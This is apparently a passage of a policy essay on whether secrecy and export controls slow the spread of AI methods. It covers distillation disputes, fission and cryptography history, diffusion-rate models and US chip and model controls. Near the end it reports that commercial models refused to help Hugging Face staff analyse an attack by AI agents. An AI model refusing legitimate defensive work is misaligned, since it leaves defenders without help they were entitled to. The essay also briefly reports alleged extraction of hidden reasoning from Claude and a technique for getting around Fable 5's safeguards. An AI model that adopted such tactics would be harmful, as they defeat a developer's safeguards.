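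The best open models take about six months to match the best closed ones. If DeepMind uses a method in a new model and publishes it six months later, open developers may already have an equally good model, with or without that method. The six-month embargo would then protect DeepMind's lead for most of the time it was worth protecting. The papers DeepMind never publishes matter more, but outsiders can't count them.

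The system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their models in 2026 describe safety tests at length and training only in outline. They include the broad kinds of data and the use of reinforcement learning, but not the rewards, the settings or the amount of computing. Developers averaged 40 points out of 100 in the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, down from 58 the year before. Some of the questions changed between the two editions, so part of the drop may come from a harder test.

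Chinese developers of open models still publish their methods, as Moonshot did with its fixes for Muon. A method that an American laboratory keeps secret therefore stays secret only until someone who publishes also finds it.

### How a model's outputs give its training away

A developer that sells access to a model also sells examples of what its secret method achieved. A rival that distills the model trains its own on the answers. For each answer, this training reduces

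−Σ ln q<sub>t</sub>

where q<sub>t</sub> is the probability that the rival's model gives to token t of the answer, given the question and everything before that token. As the sum falls, the rival's model becomes more likely to answer as the original would. None of this requires knowledge of the original's rewards, data or design.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero needed thousands of rounds of reinforcement learning before it regularly checked its own work. Once a model does this, the checking appears in the text it writes. Another model can then learn to check its work through distillation, by imitating that text, without repeating the long search that produced the behavior.

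OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, which made it harder to train other models on its outputs, but a university group still matched o1-preview on AIME by training on the visible solutions. The surest protection is not to sell access, but the developer then gives up the income. Outputs that customers have already posted online would also remain there, and other companies collect them with the rest of the web.

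### The accusations and DeepSeek's denial

In January 2025, days after R1's release, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed accounts they believed were linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in late 2024. OpenAI repeated the charge in a February 2026 memo to the US House committee on China. It said that people connected to DeepSeek had disguised where their requests came from to get around OpenAI's restrictions.

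Anthropic made the most specific accusations later that month. It said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude:

- MiniMax, more than 13 million
- Moonshot, more than 3.4 million
- DeepSeek, more than 150,000

Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, details of the requests and information from other firms. It also said DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would be a way to collect reasoning even when the original reasoning was hidden.

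These numbers are large enough to matter, since DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to distill R1 into its smaller models and other groups got good results with about 1,000. However, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the underlying records, and both compete with the companies they accuse. An exchange also doesn't prove that anyone trained on it, because developers routinely test rival models to compare them with their own.

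The House committee had already sided with OpenAI in April 2025, when it concluded that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation and called for tighter export controls. But the committee relied partly on what OpenAI had told it, so its finding is not independent confirmation.

When *Nature* reviewed DeepSeek's paper on R1, the company told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (September 2025). It acknowledged that R1's base model had learned from web pages, which would have included text written by AI. Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure of DeepSeek's claim, but he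 thought other groups' replications showed that its recipe was probably good enough without OpenAI's outputs.

Tunstall's argument is reasonable, but it shows only that DeepSeek didn't need to copy. The replications that used reinforcement learning alone also scored well below R1, and most started from Alibaba's base models, which may themselves have been trained on AI-written text. DeepSeek's denial is narrower than the accusation because it covers only examples of reasoning, not every use of OpenAI's outputs. Only DeepSeek's training data could settle the matter, and DeepSeek has not released it.

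The dispute affects what we can conclude from the four months between o1 and R1. If DeepSeek is telling the truth that it didn't train on o1's answers, they show how long a strong competitor needed to find the method for itself once it knew the result was possible. If it did train on them, the four months partly measure how fast a competitor can copy a capability through a paid service, and OpenAI could have slowed DeepSeek more by policing how customers used o1 than by keeping its method secret.

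## Late secrecy in nuclear physics and cryptography

Secrecy across a whole field requires the cooperation of every group that could make the same discovery, whereas a company that withholds a method only has to keep its own staff quiet. Physicists tried to establish field-wide secrecy for nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940. In the late 1970s the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, tried to restrain academic cryptographers. Both attempts began after experts had recognized the importance of the ideas.

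### Szilard's plan and Joliot's refusal

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that neutrons could break uranium into lighter elements. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the nucleus was splitting, a process called fission, and laboratories in Copenhagen and the United States confirmed it by the end of January 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had been looking for such a process since 1933, so he saw the danger at once. If each fission released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei in a chain reaction and perhaps cause an enormous explosion.

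*Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, uses the physicists' papers and later interviews to reconstruct what followed. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and promised to send a cable if they agreed to stop. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought a chain reaction unlikely and had answered Szilard's suggestion of secrecy with "Nuts!" No cable came, and in mid-March Joliot's group published evidence that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had independently found the same thing but asked their journal to hold their papers.

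On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

Joliot refused to join the pact. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his group feared losing credit and research money to anyone who broke the agreement. As far as the group knew, its only supporters were two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. An American news agency had also wrongly reported that a Washington laboratory had announced the French result, so the secret seemed to be out.

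On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Weart credits this paper with prompting physicists to alert the British and German governments, and possibly the Soviet one. He also found that only Paris and Columbia were doing experiments to measure these neutrons, although the French and Fermi had both assumed that laboratories everywhere were racing to do so. The pact had therefore depended on far fewer people than its opponents believed.

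### Self-censorship in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. American physicists continued, and their government left the decision to them. Szilard withheld his calculations for a nuclear reactor in February 1940. In May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element that could undergo fission. The element was plutonium, which turned out to be the easiest route to a bomb.

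On 15 June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the process Turner had described, without having connected it with fission. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who was already asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee showed sensitive papers to a limited number of researchers and promised to publish them eventually with their original dates. Within weeks, about 18 months after fission was discovered, the committee had complete control over American publication on the subject.

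### The graphite measurement

Historians have argued most about one withheld result, a single number. Slow neutrons split the useful part of natural uranium much better than fast ones do, so a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were heavy water, which was extremely scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon that factories already made by the ton.

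Physicists express the chance that a nucleus will absorb a neutron as an area, called its capture cross section. In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's as 3.0 millibarns (a millibarn is 10<sup>−27</sup> square centimetres), low enough for carbon to be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but he complied when George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, asked too.

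Nine months later, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made their own measurement in Heidelberg. They built a graphite sphere 110 centimetres across, put a neutron source at its centre, and compared the density of slow neutrons near the centre and near the edge. This gave the diffusion length L, a measure of how far slow neutrons spread before the material absorbs them. They then calculated

σ<sub>a</sub> = 1 / (3N<sup>2</sup>σ<sub>s</sub>L<sup>2</sup>)

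where σ<sub>a</sub> is the capture cross section, N is the number of atoms in a given volume and σ<sub>s</sub> is the cross section for neutrons bouncing off carbon. They had hoped for an L of 61 centimetres but found 36, so the graphite absorbed about three times as much as expected.

To separate the carbon's absorption from that of its impurities, they burned a sample and measured how many neutrons the ash absorbed. After subtracting this, they estimated pure carbon's absorption cross-section at 7.5 millibarns, just under the 7.8 at which a colleague had calculated a reactor would stop working. Bothe concluded that carbon could hardly serve as a moderator.

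Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, rechecked the experiment with a modern simulation. Bothe and Jensen had used too low a value for σ<sub>s</sub>, as had Fermi. Bothe and Jensen had also missed boron, which can escape as vapour when graphite burns, leaving too little in the ash. Wilhelm Hanle of Göttingen found it a few months later, at about seven atoms per million. With the cross section of 619 barns used in the simulation, that amount adds 7 × 10<sup>−6</sup> × 619 barns, or 4.3 millibarns, which is more than the carbon itself absorbs.

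| Material | Wartime value (millibarns) | Corrected value (millibarns) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, Germany | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Ordinary commercial graphite, United States | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Speer graphite, United States | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Purified graphite for the first reactor, United States | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | | 3.2 |

Fermi's 3.0 was close to the modern value for pure carbon, but Park and colleagues think an error in his method produced it. Fermi's team got 4.9 when they repeated the measurement in 1942. In January 1941 Fermi also burned some graphite and was surprised to find less than half the absorption that a manufacturer's boron measurement implied. Szilard guessed that the boron had evaporated, but the manufacturer's physicist doubted it. Both sides therefore faced the same unsolved problem in the same month.

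### Did the secret slow Germany down?

Weart argues that publishing Fermi's number might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists gave up on carbon and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. The French physicists who escaped to Britain also favoured heavy water, and Soviet scientists did not at first seriously consider carbon. Publishing the number could have turned all of them toward carbon.

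Park and colleagues deny that Bothe's error explains the German decision. When the German army reviewed the programme in February 1942, its experts knew about the boron but thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. Germany had received no American petroleum coke, the best raw material for pure graphite, since January 1940, and its steelmakers were short of coke of any kind. American physicists succeeded after finding an exceptionally pure coke in Pennsylvania. With the highest wartime priority, they then ordered 250 tons of graphite made in hotter furnaces. The better coke accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement in purity, and the extra heating for the rest.

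This is a strong argument that Germany could not easily have copied the American reactor, but Fermi's number would still have had some value. Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading theorist, had already estimated 3 millibarns in 1939. Bothe would have learned from a matching measurement by Fermi that his own figure was too high and that impurities were the likely reason. German physicists also had another possible source of carbon. In March 1940 Georg Joos reported that carbon made from sugar contained almost no boron, and he proposed making a few kilograms for testing. Hanle identified a suitable commercial sugar in 1942, but by then he doubted that anyone was still interested in carbon.

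If the German programme had known Fermi's result, it might have pursued this option two years earlier. Scaling up from a few kilograms to hundreds of tons in a wartime economy would still have been very hard. Secrecy may therefore have kept Germany from an option that it would have struggled to use, and there is no good way to estimate the resulting delay in months.

### Flerov notices the missing papers

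The censorship also carried the danger Bostrom described, in which the attempt to hide an idea reveals its value. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, was in the armed forces in 1942 when he looked through recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he saw that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared, concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one too.

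Flerov's inference was correct, but its effect is uncertain. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. According to the Wilson Center, Stalin started a small weapons programme in late 1942 or early 1943, prompted by his scientists and by intelligence about the British and American project. Some Soviet scientists had seen the military possibilities before Flerov noticed the gap. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* urged military use of atomic energy, citing recent research that was mostly published abroad.

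### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that requirement. In one method, Alice and Bob openly agree on two numbers, say 17 and 3. Alice secretly chooses 6 and Bob secretly chooses 7. Then:

1. Alice divides 3<sup>6</sup> by 17 and announces the remainder, 15.
2. Bob divides 3<sup>7</sup> by 17 and announces the remainder, 11.
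3. Alice divides 11<sup>6</sup> by 17, Bob divides 15<sup>7</sup> by 17, and both get a remainder of 8.

They can now use 8 as a key, although neither has sent it. An eavesdropper who has heard 17, 3, 15 and 11 would still need one of the secret numbers. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, no one knows a practical way to find either one using ordinary computers. Unlike a physicist who read about reactors, a competent programmer who reads this description has nearly everything needed to try the method.

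Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, discovered the idea first. James Ellis showed in 1970 that encryption without a shared secret was possible, and Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997, but academics made the same discoveries independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the method above in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT announced RSA, which matched Cocks's method, in 1977. GCHQ had the concept to itself for about six years, and the working methods for three or four.

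### The NSA's attempts at control

The NSA acted after the Stanford paper was public. It accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material but still regarded their technique as classified, according to an internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) cites. In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer warned the engineering society that had published Hellman's work that it might be breaking arms export law. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, said Meyer had acted on his own. Hellman's students had planned to present papers that October, and Hellman presented them instead because Stanford's lawyer thought a professor would be easier to defend in court. By then the MIT researchers had offered their report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it.

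The US government had more power over patents. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee to keep an encryption device secret. Violating the order carried a penalty of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The government withdrew the order about two months later, in June, after protests. In October it withdrew a similar order against a voice scrambler.

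Inman first sought a law like the one that makes nuclear weapons data secret from the moment anyone produces it, but found no political support. Some recent proposals for AI also cite that nuclear law. Inman then helped set up a voluntary scheme. From about 1981, cryptographers could send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal, and the agency would suggest changes or delays, which neither authors nor journals had to accept.

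*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that by 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, or about 4%. The agency resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction, and no one has shown that the changes delayed a foreign government. The NSA worried that a major breakthrough might slip through, and that this would become more likely as more people entered the field.

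Accounts differ on how the scheme ended. Pierce already considered it a failure in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (1984). Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it ran for about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect, with only a few requests for changes. The scheme may have formally remained in place after most researchers had stopped using it.

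The NSA was more successful at weakening products than at restricting papers. In the 1970s it wanted a 48-bit key for the government's new encryption standard, which IBM had designed with 64 bits, and they settled on 56. That left an attacker with 256 times fewer keys to try than 64 bits would have. As late as 1996, American arms export controls still covered most encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits, although foreign programmers had long been able to read about strong encryption.

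Inman also recalled that encryption spread more slowly than he had feared, because for years few people outside governments wanted it. Foreign governments may therefore have kept using weaker codes for reasons unrelated to the paper reviews.

### What made secrecy easier, and whether machine learning shares it

Nuclear physics and cryptography were small fields compared with AI, where researchers post tens of thousands of preprints a year. Two laboratories could have kept the neutron result secret in early 1939, and Wallerstein counted only a few dozen cryptographers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. Only a few companies can train the largest AI models, so few people might discover an idea that works only at that scale, but most of the methods in this history began in public research.

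Expert reviewers can also miss an important idea. The NSA approved the grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA because his proposal was worded too generally for the agency to see the threat. A reviewer of the first GRPO paper would have had just as little reason to expect R1, because the paper's results were modest.

Secrecy was also more useful when outsiders lacked a measurement than when they lacked a concept. German physicists already understood reactors, but one bad measurement led them to reject graphite. In public-key cryptography, most of the secret was the concept, which publication revealed. R1 was more like cryptography, because its main lesson was a concept and the DAPO team could find its own settings by experiment.

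Developers have fewer chances to correct a mistake when training runs are large. If DeepMind had kept its 2022 scaling laws private, competitors might have gone on making their models too large, much as Bothe's figure kept German physicists working with heavy water. But competitors could also have found the laws by running the same tests, which several could afford.

Scarce materials protected the American lead in graphite, since Germany would still have lacked good coke even if Fermi had published everything. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is advanced chips. Their scarcity limits who can pretrain a large model, but it does much less to protect a post-training method like R1's. If a chip shortage delays a rival, that delay is not evidence that secrecy worked.

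The physicists of 1940 had a common enemy. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed censorship six months earlier, but he accepted it as German troops overran France. American cryptographers in 1977 felt no such threat, and they saw that businesses and private citizens needed better codes. Machine learning developers mostly compete with one another, and some gain customers or prestige by publishing. Rivalry between the United States and China might persuade researchers in one country to keep their findings secret, but it would not stop those in the other from publishing, and Chinese companies have published some of the most useful methods.

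Fission also had no paying customers in 1940, so no company lost sales when censorship denied physicists credit for their work. Inman blamed the collapse of his scheme on the growing uses of cryptography, and machine learning already has far more commercial users than cryptography had then.

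## How to calculate the delay a late control buys

Nobody knows how many months, if any, Germany lost because Fermi withheld his graphite measurement. To calculate such a delay, we would need to know how long a group waited under secrecy and how long it would have waited without it. We can put guesses for both into a simple model and see how much the answer depends on them.

### Adding up the routes

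Suppose a group that lacks an idea has the same small chance of acquiring it every day. If the rate is r per year, the daily chance is about r/365. The chance that the group still lacks the idea after t years is

e<sup>−rt</sup>

and its average wait is 1/r years. At a rate of 2 a year, for example, the daily chance is about 0.55% and the average wait is six months. After six months, the chance that the group still lacks the idea is e<sup>−1</sup>, or 37%.

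An idea can reach a group through rediscovery, leaks, staff moves or distillation. If these routes are independent, their rates add, and a control that closes one route subtracts that route's rate from the total.

Cottier estimated a six-month wait until some other developer found GPT-3's lesson independently, which implies a rediscovery rate of 2 a year for all other developers combined. Suppose, for illustration, that leaks added another 1 a year. The leak rate is invented because Cottier did not study leaks, although he suspected that information sometimes passes between laboratories. He noted in *Drivers of large language model diffusion* that a journalist's article seemed to refer to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, or to early work on it, 11 months before the company announced it.

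With a total rate of 3 a year, the first outsider gets the idea after four months on average. If OpenAI had stopped every leak, the average would have returned to six months, a gain of two months. In general, if a is the combined rate of the routes that stay open and b is the rate of the route that closes, the gain is

1/a − 1/(a + b)

The gain can never exceed 1/a, however bad the leaks were, because the idea still gets out through the other routes. It also depends heavily on a. Stopping the same leaks would gain about two days if rediscovery took one month on average, the low end of Cottier's interval, and nearly 11 months if it took 18 months, the high end.

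### The groups a late control can still reach

A late control can delay only the groups that don't yet have the idea. To estimate how many those are, we need the rate at which each group acquires it. If four developers had been equally likely to rediscover GPT-3's lesson, each would have had a rate of only 0.5 a year, or an average wait of two years. Each group's rate is much higher once everyone knows what to look for, and higher still once someone publishes a recipe. The table shows the share of groups that still lack an idea when a control begins, for three invented rates.

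| Control begins after recognition by | 1 a year | 3 a year | 12 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 78% | 37% |
| 3 months | 78% | 47% | 5% |
| 6 months | 61% | 22% | 0.25% |
| 12 months | 37% | 5% | Under 0.001% |

A rate of 12 a year means an average wait of one month, which is plausible after open publication of a method that takes little compute. The first outside demonstrations of R1's method appeared within a week.

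Suppose a control starts after s years and cuts each group's rate from r to a lower rate c. Averaged over all groups, including those it came too late to affect, the delay is

e<sup>−rs</sup> × (1/c − 1/r)

If the control stops leaks and cuts the rate from 3 a year to 2, starting it immediately adds a delay of two months. If it starts six months late, the groups that still lack the idea are delayed by the same two months, but the average delay over all groups is only about two weeks. After open publication, even a control that did the impossible and erased every public copy, cutting the rate from 12 a year to 2, would add an average delay of nine hours if it started six months late.

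A government worried about one particular rival should look at the table instead of the average. At a rate of 3 a year, a control that starts after six months has a 22% chance of being in time for that rival.

Groups also differ in speed. Suppose half of them acquire ideas at a rate of 5 a year and the other half at 1 a year. After six months, 34% of all the groups still lack the idea, and nearly nine in ten of those are slow ones. A control imposed at that point mostly delays the slow groups, so it helps little if the government was mainly worried about the fast ones.

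The number of groups matters most when the aim is to keep an idea from everybody. With n independent groups, the chance that none of them has the idea after t years is e<sup>−nrt</sup>. If each group's rate r is 3 a year, the chance after six months is 22% with one group, 5% with two, 1% with three and 0.06% with five. The first of the five gets the idea after 24 days on average, and the last after about nine months. A control may therefore be too late to keep an idea exclusive but still early enough to delay some of the groups.

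### How long governments take

Before a control can begin, officials have to notice the problem, agree on a response and bring it into force. American rules on chips and models provide some dates.

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. One month later Nvidia disclosed the A800, a chip for Chinese customers that stayed within the new limits. According to Euronews (2022), the A800 went into production in the third quarter, so Nvidia was already making a compliant chip before BIS published the full rule. Nvidia had known since August that its A100 chip was on the control list.

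BIS closed this gap with a second rule, released on 17 October 2023, 344 days after Nvidia's disclosure. CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* describes one of the rule's provisions as largely aimed at the A800 and similar chips. Radio Free Asia's *US expands chip export ban to China* (2023) reported that sales of the A800 to China would now be illegal. The rule took effect on 17 November, but Reuters (2023) reported that regulators had moved the date up to 23 October for Nvidia.

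The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to act quickly by issuing both rules without proposing them first and taking comments afterwards. Some companies had asked for more notice, but BIS refused to give them six months because Chinese users could have used that time to buy key chip-making equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Stockpiling a published method means downloading the paper and code, which takes minutes, so even the 30 days' notice that BIS allowed in 2023 would be far too long.

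A second gap stayed open much longer. A Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could still rent time on them in a data centre abroad. BIS asked for comments on the risks of rented computing in its October 2023 rule, according to Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing* (2023). BIS released a rule against the practice 37 months later, on 16 November 2026. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives 19 November as the rule's expected effective date.

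Officials had known about the problem all along but disagreed about what they could do. BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover computing services, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had backed a bill to extend its powers, and that government departments were split over whether to issue the rule. Once the rule was issued, operators already serving the restricted companies still had 90 days to obtain a licence.

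A rule can also be in force without having any effect. In January 2025 BIS issued the first export controls on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It believed that no existing model met the conditions, so this time officials were acting early. But in the November 2026 rule that repealed these controls, BIS wrote that the regulation containing them "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The controls sensibly allowed for diffusion by exempting published weights, as well as any closed model trained with less computing than the most powerful published one, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025).

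The fastest control came three days after release. Anthropic introduced its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and on 12 June it received an export control directive to cut off all foreign nationals. It began removing access for every customer the same day. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* reports that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time. Anthropic restored customers' access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

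For each of these intervals, the last two columns below show the share of groups that, under the model, would still lack an idea on the day the control took effect if the control had targeted that idea.

| Control | Clock starts | Decision | In force | Days | At 0.5 a year | At 3 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the A800 | Nvidia discloses the chip, 7 November 2022 | 17 October 2023 | 17 November 2023 | 375 | 60% | 5% |
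| Limits on rented computing | BIS asks for comments, 17 October 2023 | 16 November 2026 | Due 19 November 2026 | 1,129 | 21% | 0.01% |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic introduces them, 9 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 3 | 99.6% | 98% |

The starting points are not strictly comparable, since officials may have learned of a problem before or after these dates, but they allow a rough comparison with the histories of R1 and GPT-3. If R1's release had prompted a control that took as long as the A800 ban, it would have come into force at the end of January 2026. Outsiders had matched DeepSeek's results on a smaller base model by the end of March 2025. With the same delay, a control prompted by the public excitement over GPT-3 in July 2020 would have arrived in July 2021, after the first rival model but more than nine months before Meta shared the weights of its GPT-3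 copy. A year's delay would therefore have made a control much less effective for a cheap post-training method than for a model that few could afford to train.

The order against Anthropic was quick because one company ran both models on servers it controlled and could switch them off. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, anyone would have had three days to download a copy.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects to the order on other grounds. The company understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the technique had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government had not published its evidence. But if the company was right, the order took a tool away from defenders while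 attackers could switch to another model.

### Commey's model of adversaries and defenders

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, expresses this concern mathematically. He considers a developer that already has an AI model useful for both attack and defence, and assumes that different groups find substitutes at different rates. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, might steal the weights, distill the model or use a foreign rival's. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open software, often can't. In his main example, which uses illustrative numbers, adversaries find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so their average waits are about 13 and 17 months.

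To compare the groups over the long run, Commey adds up their time with the capability but counts later years for less. If ρ is the discount rate, a group with rate r can expect

r / (ρ(r + ρ))

discounted years of access under restriction. With his ρ of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 and defenders 1.90, whereas immediate release would give both groups 2.86. Restriction therefore costs both groups some access, but it costs the defenders more. This happens whenever adversaries have the higher rate, whatever the discount rate.

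A government may care more about a particular date. Under restriction, the chance that a group still lacks a substitute after t years is e<sup>−rt</sup>, so immediate release would raise its chance of having the capability by that amount. At one year, the increase is 39 percentage points for the adversaries and 50 for the defenders.

These figures treat the capability as equally useful to both sides. In Commey's main example it is slightly more useful to adversaries, with a value of 1.10 for them and 0.95 for defenders. Multiplying by these values reverses the result for the first seven months, so release adds more to adversaries than to defenders until that period ends.

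Developers should sometimes withhold a model even when adversaries are faster. Many would-be attackers have neither the skill nor the money to find a substitute, so release gives them nearly the whole capability at once. Nobody can recall the weights if the harm is worse than expected. An attacker also needs only one flaw, and defenders may need months to repair it and get people to install the repair.

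Commey compares four policies that include these costs: permanent restriction, early access for selected defenders followed by release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with few safeguards. In his main example, early access for defenders is best even though adversaries are faster, but it is only narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. He then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Release with safeguards came first in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, restriction in 18.3% and release with few safeguards in 6.8%. Restriction's share varied between 7.7% and 32.3% when he narrowed or widened the range of assumptions. He warns against reading these shares as probabilities.

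Early access helps only if the defenders finish installing their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate m, adversaries find substitutes at a rate r and the head start lasts w years, the chance of this is

m / (m + r) × (1 − e<sup>−(m + r)w</sup>)

With Commey's deployment rate of 2.5 a year, a six-month head start works 60% of the time. If officials took 375 days to arrange it, as they did to ban the A800, and adversaries looked for a substitute throughout, it would work 22% of the time. Slow defenders gain little even from a long head start. In another of Commey's examples, defenders deploy at 0.5 a year and adversaries find substitutes at 4 a year. A one-year head start then works 11% of the time, and a permanent one works hardly any more often.

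Restrictions have hindered a defender in at least one real case. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, its staff asked commercial models to help analyse the attack. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff used GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines. Commey points out that this was a single incident with no controlled comparison. The incident also shows that a capable defender could find a substitute quickly.

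### Where the assumptions fail

The constant-rate assumption is most obviously wrong at the start. With an average wait of six months, the formula puts nine out of ten waits between nine days and 18 months. Cottier's interval has the same upper end but starts at one month, which is reasonable because nobody can train a large model in nine days. If a project needs at least three months, plus a random delay that averages three more, a control that starts after two months is in time for every group, instead of the 72% that a constant rate implies. But after a year, only 5% of groups still lack the capability, instead of 14%. For expensive models, the simple formula therefore underestimates how much quick controls help and overestimates how much slow ones do.

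Rates also change over time. They jump when an idea's importance becomes public, rise as others release tools and data, and may rise again when a government announces a control and people hurry to get copies. Commey reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimated the lag of open models on cyber tasks at six to ten months in 2025 and four to seven months in 2026. Commey cautions that the midpoints are not average waits, but if they were, the rate would have risen from 1.5 to about 2.2 a year.

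Groups don't acquire ideas independently either, because one publication can inform them all on the same day. Suppose five groups each have a rate of 3 a year, but 2 of that 3 comes from the chance that somebody publishes. Each group still has a 22% chance of lacking the idea after six months. But the chance that all five lack it is 3%, compared with 0.06% if they were independent, because most of each group's chance of learning it comes from the same source. Complete secrecy is therefore more likely to hold, but stopping private leaks does nothing to prevent a publication from ending it for everyone. Commey's model leaves out shared events of this kind.

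He also treats access as all or nothing. Moonshot published Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights in July 2026, but recommends running the model on at least 64 AI chips, which a small hospital or a volunteer is unlikely to have. Partial reproductions, like the early ones of R1, also arrive well before full ones, so a calculation needs a separate rate for each outcome, such as partial or full reproduction.

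The biggest weakness is that nobody has measured the rates. Commey lists six quantities that his model requires and no one has estimated, including how long adversaries and defenders need to get a substitute. If we read Cottier's interval as uncertainty about the average wait for rediscovery, the chance that nobody else has found an idea after six months could be anywhere from 0.25% to 72%.

Researchers could do better by following groups from the day they recognize an idea's importance, including those that never acquire it. They would estimate the rate by dividing the number of groups that acquired the idea by the total time all the groups spent without it. Suppose they follow ten groups for a year, and four acquire the idea after 3, 5, 8 and 10 months. The ten groups spent a total of 98 months without it, so the estimated rate is about 0.5 a year. Counting only the four successes would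 give an average wait of six and a half months and a rate of 1.8 a year, almost four times too high.

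## Proposals for controls after recognition, and the objections

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 open research questions, including what could limit the spread of an algorithmic secret after its release. It leaves that question unanswered. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that thinks advanced AI will probably cause human extinction unless governments halt its development. Most of the proposals below come from MIRI. They are meant to stop AI progress in general, but several would also work against a method that is already public.

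Even after a method becomes public, researchers can usually still withhold something. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, ranks eight levels of release: a mere idea, a concept paper, pseudocode (an outline of a program), a detailed paper, training data, trained models, source code and a ready-made product. The more researchers release, the less expertise an imitator needs. DeepSeek released R1 with a paper and trained models but withheld the data and many settings. A government that acted a week later could have tried to protect what was still secret, stop other groups from adding to what DeepSeek had released, or restrict how anyone used the method.

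### The draft agreement

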